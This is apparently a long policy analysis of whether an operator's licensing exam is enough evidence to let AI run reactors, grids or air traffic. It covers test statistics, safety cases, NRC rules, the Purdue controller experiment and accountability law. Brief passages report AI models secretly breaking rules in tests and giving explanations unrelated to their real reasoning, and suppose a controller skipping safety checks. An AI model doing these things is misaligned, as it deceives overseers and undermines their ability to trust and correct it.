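Automatic protection is one reason dangerous failures can be much rarer than operators' mistakes. Suppose operators' mistakes at a plant require the protection to act once a year, and it fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Those mistakes would then lead to a dangerous failure only about once in 10,000 years.

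The record of earlier licensed operators is also evidence about each new candidate, because the earlier operators were much like the candidate. Software is harder to compare, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs were. A good record for one program may therefore be little evidence about a different one, but it does apply to identical copies. If 100 copies of a program ran for a year, they would provide almost 900,000 hours of evidence about every copy, as long as nobody changed the program and the plants were alike.

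Someone who thinks the test is enough could reply that the same protection would back up a machine. If a plant can tolerate a person who mishandles one demand in 100, it can tolerate a machine that does the same. 300 trials without a failure would be enough to show that the machine met this standard. This is a good argument against holding the machine to 1 in 10 million. But an operator's test includes far fewer than 300 varied emergencies, and the protection has to work as well with the machine as it does with people. If the machine triggered the protection ten times as often, there would be ten times as many dangerous failures. A machine might also override the protection, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency cooling water.

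### Simulation

Testers can get more trials by simulating them. A hundred simulators running hour-long scenarios in real time could finish 30,000 in less than two weeks. Simulation suits emergencies because they are rare. Butler and Finelli showed that, for trials of the same length, a system that acts less often takes less time to test to a given failure rate per hour. If each simulated trial takes a tenth of a second, testing to their one-in-a-billion standard takes over a million years for a system that acts ten times a second, but only 16 days for one that acts once a month. They warned that this calculation was optimistic, because systems that act less often usually need longer trials and someone has to work out whether each response was right.

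Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but they thought the main doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that marks the results could be trusted. If there is a 2% chance that a simulator gets something important wrong and its results are worthless, a regulator can never be more than 98% confident from simulation alone that failures are rare enough, however many runs the machine passes. A simulator that assumed Spain's generators followed the voltage rules would have had this kind of error.

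Marking the runs is just as difficult, because no team of instructors could watch 30,000 half-hour air traffic runs, and a marking program might miss flaws like the ones instructors found in Hawk. Instructors could mark a random sample themselves to see how often the program was wrong.

### Running in the shadow of a human operator

In shadow operation, a person runs the plant while the machine receives live readings and records what it would do. This avoids the simulator's errors because the readings include real sensor faults and weather. Salako and Muhammad include shadow operation among the trials that can support a reliability claim before a system goes into use.

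The machine is hard to assess when it disagrees with the crew. If it would have shut the reactor down but the crew carried on safely, it probably raised a false alarm. If the crew shut the reactor down and the machine would have carried on, nobody can observe what would have happened. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem with a car that brakes, where a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Assessors have to model what would have happened otherwise, so they are relying on a simulator again.

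Shadow operation also never tests how the machine handles the results of its own mistakes, because the person's actions determine what happens next. Emergencies are rare too, and if 100 plants each had one serious disturbance a year, it would take 300 years to observe 30,000. Shadow operation is therefore better for testing routine work and finding errors in a simulator than for showing that a machine rarely fails in an emergency.

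### Starting small

A regulator could let a machine operate in a few places, or do a few tasks, and expand its role as its record grows. Kalra and Paddock thought pilot studies might be an essential step before driverless cars were widely used. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company limits the size of each stage to what the evidence so far supports.

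Building a failure-free record in stages is slow without other evidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the next stage can be at most one-nineteenth as long as the record so far if it is to have a 95% chance of passing without a failure. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the next stage could last about 53 hours, and doubling the record would take 14 stages. Good evidence from simulation or design would allow longer stages.

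Staged deployment also exposes the public to some risk before anyone knows how large it is. Littlewood and Strigini say that accepting a lower standard at the start of a system's life is a social and political decision, and that engineers shouldn't stretch the technical evidence to make it look like a technical one. At a reactor, it would make sense to start the system on adjustments that take effect slowly and a crew could easily reverse. This would limit the harm from early mistakes, but success at slow adjustments would be weak evidence of how the system would handle emergencies.

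### Proofs and overrides

A mathematical proof can cover every case within a model without running any of them. Engineers might prove that a controller never withdraws the control rods while the measured power is above a limit. They couldn't prove that it will "operate the reactor well", because nobody can define that precisely enough. Proof therefore works best for a small controller with a narrow job.

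Even then, the proof could contain an error, although Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to make this much less likely. They saw a more basic problem, which was that the model might not match the plant. For example, a proof about measured power doesn't help if the sensor is wrong. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false, so an assessor had little basis for deciding how much to trust a proof.

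An independent override lets a complicated machine run the plant while a simpler system blocks unsafe actions. Reactors already have this kind of protection. Salako and Muhammad describe a version for driverless cars. One channel proposes how to drive, a checker accepts or rejects each proposal, and a fallback channel brings the car to a low-risk state if necessary. With this design, engineers need very strong evidence only about the simple parts.

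The calculation still depends on the override not failing at the same moment as the machine, and testing can't easily establish that. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together once in 10 billion hours. Even if they failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program each ran a million test cases, and failed together much more often than independent programs would have. An override that uses its own sensors and different technology should share fewer faults with the machine than a second learned system would.

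An override also works only if there is a safe action for it to take. A reactor can shut down, although someone must keep cooling it. Air traffic control can't stop while aircraft are in the air. On a grid, disconnecting equipment can make matters worse, as it did in Spain. Independent protection is therefore a much stronger argument for automating a reactor than for automating a control tower.

### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

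A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It divides the overall claim into smaller ones and sets out the evidence for each. Koopman demands engineering evidence as well as a driving test, and both would fit naturally into a safety case. A safety case for a machine that raises and lowers a reactor's power by itself might include the following claims.

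| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The protection will shut the reactor down if the machine exceeds its limits | Separate hardware, a proof of its logic and its own test record | A faulty sensor that both systems use |
| The machine will rarely cause the protection to act | Thousands of simulated scenarios and a period of shadow operation | An unrealistic simulator or unreliable marking |
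| The machine has the knowledge that the job requires | The operator's written and practical tests | Exposure to the questions, or gaps that the tests don't cover |
| Updates won't make the machine less safe | Repeated simulations and a comparison of the old and new versions' decisions | A change that the utility doesn't know about |

More kinds of evidence don't automatically make the case stronger. If the argument depends on four independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%. Littlewood and Strigini complained that people often combined different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly, and found that combining them rigorously gave only a modest gain when each was weak.

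Salako and Muhammad propose using statistical limits on failure as claims within a safety case, alongside evidence about how developers built the system. Unlike an examination result, the case would stay open to revision while the system was in use. An assessor would recalculate the limits as operating experience accumulated and after an update or a change in the system's surroundings.

The operator's test mainly provides evidence for the claim about knowledge. It takes much less effort than thousands of simulator runs or a year of shadow operation, so it makes sense to use it first. If a machine fails questions about the plant it is supposed to run, its developers should find out why before going further. If it passes, the claims about the protection, about how often the machine triggers it and about updates still need their own evidence. Some machines might not need the test at all. A simple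 controller that holds a reactor's power steady, with strong protection behind it, could have a sound safety case without being able to answer exam questions.

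## What do regulators require before automation replaces an operator?

If a controller can have a sound safety case without passing an exam, a regulator can approve it without treating it as a license candidate. American nuclear law already separates people from equipment. The Atomic Energy Act defines an operator as an individual who manipulates a reactor's controls, and it requires the NRC to license individuals for that job. A machine isn't eligible for that license. The NRC reviews its design as part of the plant, and the company that wants to use it has to justify it much as it would justify a pump or a shutdown system. A machine's exam score therefore has no obvious place in the process.

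### Plants that stay safe without an operator

In March 2026, the NRC completed Part 53, a framework for new commercial reactors that sets out when a plant can depend less on its operators. *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that developers can choose Part 53 or the older rules, which the NRC wrote largely for water-cooled reactors like those operating today.

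Part 53 has two classes of plant. At an interaction-dependent plant, operators may have to act to bring an accident under control. A self-reliant-mitigation facility must be able to do this without them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria for the self-reliant class:

1. The plant meets the NRC's safety criteria even if nobody does anything to limit an accident.
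2. A risk assessment shows that the plant stays within its limits in every event analysed, again without human action.
3. No function needed for safety depends on a person.
4. Credible human mistakes can't disable the safety features, and nobody has to operate them by hand if equipment fails.
5. The plant has enough backup layers of protection without counting on any important human action.

A plant can meet the fourth criterion through its physics or through engineered protection against mistakes. For example, a small reactor might lose its leftover heat to the surrounding air fast enough that nobody has to start a pump. Operators at Three Mile Island were able to cut back the emergency cooling water, so that plant would have failed this criterion.

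A self-reliant plant can use generally licensed reactor operators. Their licence takes effect without an application to the NRC, and the NRC doesn't issue a document to each person. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that these operators qualify on a reactor design. *Human-System Interaction in NRC's Risk-Informed Framework for Advanced Reactors* (Green, Buchanan and D'Agostino, 2025) lists other relaxations in the draft rule. The plant would run its own operator licensing programme, the NRC would not have to attend the examinations, and operators would not have to meet medical requirements. Green, Buchanan and D'Agostino work for the NRC but were giving their own views.

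People at these plants therefore still take an examination, but much less depends on the result. Suppose an event that could damage the reactor happens once in 100 years. At a plant that relies on its operator to respond, an operator who fails one time in 100 would cause an accident about once in 10,000 years, and one who fails one time in ten, about once in 1,000 years. At a self-reliant plant whose safety features fail once in 100,000 events, an accident would happen about once in 10 million years with either operator.

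The NRC relaxes its demands on the operator of a self-reliant plant because the plant's design limits the harm an operator can do, and no exam score would help a plant meet any of the five criteria. Letting a machine run such a plant once it has passed the plant's examination may be reasonable, but this wouldn't show that a pass is enough, because a machine that failed would be almost as safe there.

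The fourth criterion may also be too narrow for a machine, because it asks an applicant to consider what a confused or careless person might do at the controls. A faulty program might do something else, such as send hundreds of contradictory commands in a minute. A company that wanted a machine to operate a self-reliant plant would need to repeat the analysis for the machine's possible errors. The methods for analyzing human errors are also unfinished. Green and colleagues said that the NRC needed new ways to assess how well a plant withstands human error, and that the industry used words such as "passive" and "inherent" inconsistently.

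### How far the NRC has gone towards autonomous operation

The summary of the rule on the NRC's *Part 53* page lists smaller staffs, remote operation and automatic load following, but not autonomous operation. Load following means changing a plant's output to match demand, and a signal from outside the plant can trigger the change if appropriate measures are in place. Green and colleagues mentioned "potential remote/autonomous operation" as a result of the low staffing requirements for self-reliant plants. But they also gave reasons to keep people involved, including backing up the automation, dealing with systems left in the wrong state, and notifying the NRC when something happens. Part 53 makes it easier to propose a plant that mostly runs itself, but it does not approve an AI operator.

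The NRC's strategic plan for AI, published in 2023, describes uses ranging from AI that gives people information to AI that makes decisions with no human intervention. According to the plan, more autonomous uses may need closer scrutiny. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026), written by two NRC psychologists, reports that NRC staff are still working out what that scrutiny should involve. It cites a 2026 NRC report that defines autonomous operation and discusses where reviewers need new guidance.

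Morrow and Hughes Green are particularly concerned about plants that run themselves most of the time but still need people in unexpected conditions. Operators there may lose track of what the plant is doing, then have to take over suddenly in an emergency. They may trust the automation too much or too little, and they get little practice at the manual actions that matter most. An operator whose only control is a basic shutdown has a simpler job. Partial automation can therefore be more demanding for operators than either manual control or near-full automation.

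The NRC wants a practical test of such designs, called integrated system validation. The applicant puts operators through realistic normal and abnormal scenarios with the plant's actual displays and automation, and observers check the operators' workload and whether they carry out critical actions properly. Because this tests the people and the automation together, a machine could pass the operator's examination by itself and still do badly, for instance if its displays didn't make clear what it was about to do.

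### Evidence from other reactors

In October 2026, the NRC also completed a rule that lets companies support applications for commercial reactors with results from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and that the NRC will still evaluate each project independently.

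The rule covers reactor designs, but the same approach would suit an automated controller. A company could offer two years of the controller's operation at a demonstration reactor as evidence, and would have to explain how the commercial plant's sensors, equipment and software differed. An exam result doesn't include an explanation of how the test differed from the plant.

The NRC proposed Part 57, a separate framework for very small reactors, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). A newsletter article, *NRC Part 57*, claims that the proposal could allow remote and autonomous operation, and that one licensed operator could in theory run a whole fleet from elsewhere. According to the article, the main safety requirement is that a developer show that even the worst credible release of radioactivity would produce less than a set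 dose outside the site.

Such a limit could make autonomous control much less dangerous, but it covers only radiation, not the loss of electricity. According to the newsletter's forecast, factories will build hundreds of nearly identical microreactors for places such as remote mines and military bases. A common-cause failure in a shared control program could leave many of those sites without power, even if nobody received a dangerous dose. A regulator responsible for essential services would also need evidence about the risk of such outages.

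### A learned controller at a real reactor

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory announced that a learned controller had adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University (*Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, 2026). The laboratory worked with Purdue and the University of Illinois on the project. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, calls this the first remote, automatic adjustment of a reactor's power in real time in the United States.

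The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic control loop, which repeatedly measures the power and corrects it. It then made the loop more autonomous by adding a reinforcement learning model, a program that learns by trial and error. The model ran inside software that simulates the reactor's physics. Computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia exchanged data throughout, and nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand.

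The controller only sent instructions for moving one auxiliary control rod, to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control, and Chris Ritter, who leads the laboratory's work on scientific computing and AI, said they "always have the final say in this experiment". The laboratory considers the arrangement consistent with NRC requirements because the new system works alongside the safety controls without replacing them.

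This is an advance on the language model that moved control rods only in a simulator, because a live reactor has real instruments and delays. It also started small, with independent protection in charge. But the controller's job was to hold the power steady, which is much closer to cruise control than to an operator's work in an accident. The laboratory's announcement gives no figures for how long the controller ran or how well it held the power, and reports no test with a lost connection, a faulty sensor or an emergency.

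POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) reported in February that the laboratory was working with the chipmaker Nvidia on a larger project, PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. If that project gives an AI system control over start-up, shutdown and responses to faults, its safety analysis will be a much better precedent for replacing an operator than the Purdue experiment.

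### What AI does in American plants today

Commercial reactors use AI mostly to search and write documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which said that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools during the year and most had accepted. One company, Nuclearn, had more than 65 American partners, and its products help staff look up how a plant solved similar problems before and file government paperwork faster. IEEE Spectrum stressed that people supervise the language models from Nuclearn and its competitor Atomic Canyon, and that the models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

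Atomic Canyon (2026) announced in August that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the North American nuclear fleet, after a six-month pilot of its two main functions. One uses industry documents to answer questions and cites the records it used. The other searches reports of past events at nuclear plants, so a worker can check whether another plant has had the same unusual pump fault. Its founder, Trey Lauderdale, said in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the aim was to help workers do more, not to replace them.

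Lauderdale had been blunter the year before, when Diablo Canyon in California was starting to use Atomic Canyon's earlier tool. He said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant at that time, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). A plant representative estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching the plant's databases, records and procedures. She said the tool was a "copilot", not a "decision-maker". Lauderdale sells AI to nuclear plants, so he had little commercial reason to understate its abilities, though he had reason to reassure the public.

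Some tools are moving closer to operators' decisions. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting function that will guide staff through technical questions. Nuclear News' *ANS Winter Conference* (2025) reports that the utilities Constellation and Southern Nuclear have worked with a developer on AI that forecasts how close a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits. These tools still only assist staff, but if staff nearly always follow a tool's advice, its errors can affect the plant almost as much as if it had control.

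Nuclearn (2026) plans to build decision support for operators with data from GSE Solutions, which makes simulators for operator training. Simulators are a sensible source because they can reproduce emergencies that rarely happen at real plants. But if a system has been trained on the simulator that examiners use, a good result might partly reflect that simulator's quirks, just as a good GFE score might partly reflect exposure to the published questions. Examiners would need scenarios, and preferably a simulator, that the developer had not used.

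AI also helps write the documents that regulators rely on. Bill Gates, who founded the reactor developer TerraPower, said in October 2026 that the company used AI to check its designs and help with NRC paperwork for its reactor in Wyoming. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that AI could get a regulatory or safety document "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but that the expert had to examine it and was ultimately responsible.

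At a self-reliant plant, the NRC's approval rests mostly on the safety analysis and hardly at all on the operator. Using AI to write that analysis looks less risky than using it to control the plant, because a person reads the draft before anything happens. But if the analysis leaves out an event and no reviewer notices, the plant could run for years without protection against it. Checking AI-written analysis may therefore matter more for safety at such a plant than testing whether an AI operator can answer exam questions.

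### Under 5% human intervention

The US Department of Energy has described a much larger role for AI. Rian Bahran, the department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, predicted less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations" in a slide at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in Vienna in December 2025, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. He said the department was developing software to interpret a plant's data, detect small deviations early and recommend responses.

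Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told 404 Media that the slides showed "a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop". She was concerned about combining AI-written safety analysis with so little human intervention, and said that rules for AI in other safety-critical systems usually emphasise meaningful human control. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who attended the talk, worried that small AI mistakes could build up into a serious accident, or that people would lose the knowledge and safety culture they needed to step in.

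The 5% figure is hard to judge without knowing what it is a percentage of. Reactors often run for long periods at steady power, when operators mainly watch, so automating most routine adjustments might change little. The figure also excludes emergencies, and recommending an action is only assistive use. Even if the change is this small, Guerra's concern about lost skills applies, because operators who do almost nothing in normal conditions get less practice for abnormal ones. Morrow and Hughes Green share this concern.

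Khlaaf's objection to using AI for both the safety analysis and plant operation is stronger than an objection to automation alone. Part 53 also allows a plant whose safety doesn't depend on human action, but only after the applicant has shown this through analysis that the NRC reviews. If AI writes the analysis and runs the plant, the same misunderstanding could affect both. The danger would be greater if the NRC also relied on AI in its review, as Bahran seemed to have in mind when he spoke of an AI "safety agent" that would speed up licensing.

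404 Media's article includes no reply from the department to these criticisms. The nearest thing to an official position is Idaho National Laboratory's later announcement of the Purdue experiment, which describes the department's nuclear AI programme as covering design, licensing, construction and operation "with human-in-the-loop workflows". Bahran used similar words about design in his talk. Neither statement specifies whether a person would approve each control action or only supervise.

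### Grids, aviation and the EU AI Act

Grid rules also keep certified people in the control room. NERC's standard PER-003 requires certified system operators in real-time positions that affect reliability, and NERC defines a system operator as an individual. A language model therefore couldn't fill one of these positions, even if it answered every question on NERC's examination correctly.

NERC's standards allow equipment to act without an operator. A remedial action scheme detects a condition engineers have specified, such as the loss of two particular lines, and automatically disconnects a generator or some customers to protect the rest of the grid. Under the PRC-012 standard, the owner must submit a new scheme for review before using it, and planners must evaluate it again at least every five years. The planners normally have to consider what happens if a component fails when the scheme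 is needed, or if the scheme acts when it shouldn't.

The review of remedial action schemes is a better precedent for an automated operator than the certification examination, because the reviewers ask how much damage each kind of failure would do. But it would be difficult to apply to a learned controller. Engineers can list the conditions that trigger a remedial action scheme, but they may not be able to list everything that would make a learned controller disconnect a line. They could limit which equipment the controller can switch and then review the worst it could do within those limits.

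In aviation, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance on machine learning. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, but not more advanced automation. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their training data represent those conditions, and verify the trained model. They also have to consider how people will work with the system and how to limit the remaining risk. An air traffic control program such as Hawk would need evidence of this kind even if it passed the trainees' course.

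The EU's AI Act, which applies across industries, classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage the system's risks, document how it works, and show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. People must be able to oversee the system while it runs, including by overriding or stopping it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

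Providers of these infrastructure systems assess their own compliance with the Act, which does not require an outside examiner. A provider could include an operator's test in its evidence of accuracy, but it would still have to meet all the other requirements. One of these, human oversight, limits how far a machine could replace the operator. Someone must be able to stop the system, and on a grid or in a control tower that person would also need to know how to keep things running safely afterwards.

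## Who is accountable when an automated operator fails?

The EU AI Act requires someone to oversee a high-risk system, but someone must also be accountable for the damage if oversight fails. A human operator's licence helps provide that accountability. It certifies skill and attaches duties to a named person, whom the regulator can question, discipline, bar from the industry or refer for prosecution. A machine could earn the same marks, but these measures could not hold it accountable.

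How much this matters depends on what accountability is for. It may deter carelessness, help investigators explain what went wrong, or give the people harmed someone who must answer to them and compensate them. A machine can help with only some of these purposes.

### What a licence holder can lose

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), a US reactor operator's licence covers one plant and specified controls, and the holder can't transfer it. It lasts up to six years and ends if the operator leaves the utility. The operator must follow all the NRC's rules, report a felony conviction within 30 days, take drug and alcohol tests, and never drink alcohol inside the plant's protected area. At renewal, the NRC considers past violations and reprimands as well as requalification results.

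The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence if the holder lied in the application, broke the rules, or did anything it considers a hazard to safe operation. It can also seek a civil penalty in court, and for many of the rules, a wilful violation is a crime. In 2023, the NRC barred a former reactor operator at Palo Verde in Arizona from all NRC-licensed work for five years because he had twice tested positive for cannabis while on duty. Investigators had questioned him after each test, and he had the right to request a hearing.

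The NRC's *2025 Individual Actions* (2025) lists ten people the agency cited between January and August. At least seven held or had held operators' licences. One had worked under the influence of alcohol. Another, at Arkansas Nuclear One, had visited websites unrelated to his work hundreds of times while assigned to the controls. The NRC's *Notice of Violation* (2025) warned him that further deliberate violations could lead to a criminal referral. The agency also cited the plant's owner.

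### The Quad Cities case

A more serious case began on 28 March 2023 at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, where one reactor was shut down for refuelling. A procedure required workers to close 177 drain valves, with a second check on each, because open valves would let water escape from the reactor vessel. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation* (2025) to the reactor operator in charge, he told the workers not to complete the checklist, then signed off the step as done. The water level fell by five or six inches before operators stopped the leak. The plant's rules required that the water take at least 36 hours to drain to the top of the fuel, but with the valves open it could have drained that far in 15 minutes.

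The water sprayed two workers, but their radiation exposure stayed within NRC limits, and the agency rated the event as having very low safety significance, according to the American Nuclear Society.

A senior reactor operator overseeing the work learned the cause that day, but for ten days he blamed broken hoses. The NRC's *Notice of Violation* (2025) to him describes how he submitted a false written evaluation on 6 April, then withdrew it the next day and told his supervisor the truth. He later testified under oath that he had known the evaluation was false and had feared a particular senior manager's anger. His licence ended that June. The NRC cited him in July 2025 but reduced the severity of the violation by one level, partly because he had corrected the record and accepted responsibility. The NRC (2025) also issued an order binding the company, Constellation, to corrective actions it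 had agreed to take.

### Which purposes can a machine serve?

Both operators had licences to lose, but one still skipped the checks and the other still lied. The threat of punishment may still deter other operators, whose good behaviour wouldn't appear in enforcement cases. But fear of punishment can also make operators hide mistakes. The senior operator did so because he was afraid, and this kept inspectors from learning the cause in time to assess how the plant had responded.

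Punishment can't deter a program. Developers can penalise bad decisions during training, but that shapes its behaviour without giving it anything to lose once it is running. No threat is needed to stop a program from drinking or browsing the internet on duty, but it might still skip a safety check, for example if its training had rewarded finishing quickly. The people to deter would then be those who trained it, tested it and decided to use it.

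Most of these people work for companies, and the threat of liability influences a company only if it has enough to lose. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets supplies a controller that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the developer can lose only $50 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 million a year on a measure that removed the risk, even though the measure would be worth ten times its cost. Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer could judge the risk and charged more for a riskier controller.

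A failure may be easier to explain when the operator is a machine rather than a person. The NRC's investigation into whether staff at Quad Cities had covered up the event took almost 13 months. If all of a control program's readings and decisions were recorded, investigators could establish much sooner what it had done. They could also rerun the program with one reading changed to find out what had led to the decision.

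Regulators should be more careful with a machine's explanation of its own decisions. A language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes secretly broke rules in tests. The company may also have a motive to hide information. After the Cruise collision, California officials said the company had not told them that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Regulators therefore need their own access to the records.

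Replacing a human operator with a machine makes little difference to compensation. No reactor operator could pay for a major accident, so victims already depend on the company, its insurer or the state. The change may matter more to victims who want a person to face them and admit fault. An executive can apologise for the company's decision to use a machine, but some victims will find this a poor substitute for hearing from the person who made the mistake.

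### Is accountability evidence of safety?

A developer's willingness to be held accountable can be weak evidence that its system is safe. If it accepts unlimited liability for its controller and has the assets to pay, it probably believes that the controller works. But it could be wrong, and its confidence may rest on tests that the regulator has already seen.

If two controllers are equally safe but the company behind one of them has closed, a regulator would have good reason to approve only the other. Nobody could correct the closed company's program, explain its design to investigators or pay for any damage. But it would be wrong to approve a dangerous controller because a rich company had promised to pay compensation for the deaths it caused.

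Accountability is therefore mainly a separate condition for deployment, so its absence doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, which is only about evidence. Someone could accept that claim and still refuse to let a machine run a plant until somebody agrees to be accountable for it.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough and have enough control over it. This works for an ordinary machine, where the manufacturer is responsible for defects and the user for using it properly. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for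 some of what they do.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that people would blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the system's human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the crew to fly an aircraft they no longer understood. She argued that in both accidents, much of the blame fell on operators who had limited control over events.

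Matthias and Elish describe different problems, and a regulator could easily cause the second while trying to solve the first. An obvious remedy when nobody seems responsible for a machine's decisions is to have a person in the control room approve them. That person takes on the responsibility without much control if they have only seconds to approve each decision and see only what the machine displays. The remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car that a stopped school bus didn't have active signals may deserve some blame for what the car did next, but Waymo designed a system in which one wrong answer from someone in another state could send a car past a school bus.

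One reply to Matthias is that companies can take full responsibility for learned systems, as they already do for other equipment. A utility has to pay for damage from a failed pump even if nobody could have predicted the failure. A developer may not know which mistake its controller will make, but it knows that learned systems make unexpected mistakes, and it chooses whether to sell one and what safeguards to put around it. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argued that a responsibility gap would arise only if people chose arrangements that left one.

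This is a good answer for compensation, because the law can make a company pay without finding anyone at fault, but it is less complete for blame. If the developer and the utility took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody deserves punishment. John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), and warned that people who want to punish someone may pick a scapegoat. But some accidents at conventional plants also happen without anyone behaving badly, so the gap is hardly a decisive objection to automation.

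A plant's control program may combine one company's language model, another's software and the utility's own instructions, so after an accident each could blame the others. The law can prevent this by naming the responsible company in advance.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the government to authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally" in the places and conditions intended. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a summary by a group of barristers, says the authorisation must specify those places and conditions, how to switch the self-driving feature on and off, and whether it needs a person in charge.

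Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. The public can look up that company in a register, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Insurers compensate victims under a 2018 Act, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*.

| Who | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | How the vehicle drives |
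| User-in-charge (a person in the vehicle who could take the controls) | Taking over when the vehicle properly asks |
| Licensed operator | Overseeing journeys that have no user-in-charge |
| Insurer | Compensating victims |

While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge is not guilty of an offence for how it drives, with some exceptions. This rule prevents much of the misplaced blame that Elish describes. A user may keep this protection after the government withdraws an authorisation, if they were relying on the authorisation as it stood before.

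If the company breaks its obligations, it can be fined or ordered to correct the problem or provide redress, and the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* adds that giving false safety information can be a crime if it leads to a death or serious injury. The Act therefore treats misleading the regulator as a wrong in itself, much like the NRC did at Quad Cities.

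The Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of the principles, notes that this is a higher standard than the average driver meets. When an earlier government proposed the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet even this one. The department decided against a higher standard, partly because nobody had a measurable definition of a better-than-careful driver.

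The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt the examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. They intend to use it first for commercial pilot schemes and later to support authorisation. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a comparison between automated vehicles and drivers good enough to start training as examiners. These are probably the closest any regulator has come to giving a machine the human operator's test. But the British plan combines the assessment with technical approval of the vehicle, a safety case, checks on the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring once the vehicle is on the road.

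Most of the scheme has yet to start. The first significant parts, which provide a legal basis for self-driving taxi and bus services, were in effect by summer 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the consultation on the ten draft safety principles was due to close on 9 September. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026), a minister told Parliament that the government planned to submit the final version for approval in 2027. The government had yet to consult on the details of authorisation. Nobody therefore knows how well the scheme will work after a serious crash, when a company may dispute whether its software or the user was in control.

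That dispute could be harder to settle at a power plant. A driver who takes over a car can often pull over and stop, but an operator who takes over a reactor during an accident needs time to find out what the machine has done and why. The operator could easily get the blame for a situation already beyond recovery. A similar law for plants would have to specify how much warning the machine must give, and keep the developer or utility responsible until the crew has had a fair chance to take control.

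### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from software. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers AI systems, whether they run on a local computer or over the internet. It exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that its update introduces after the sale.

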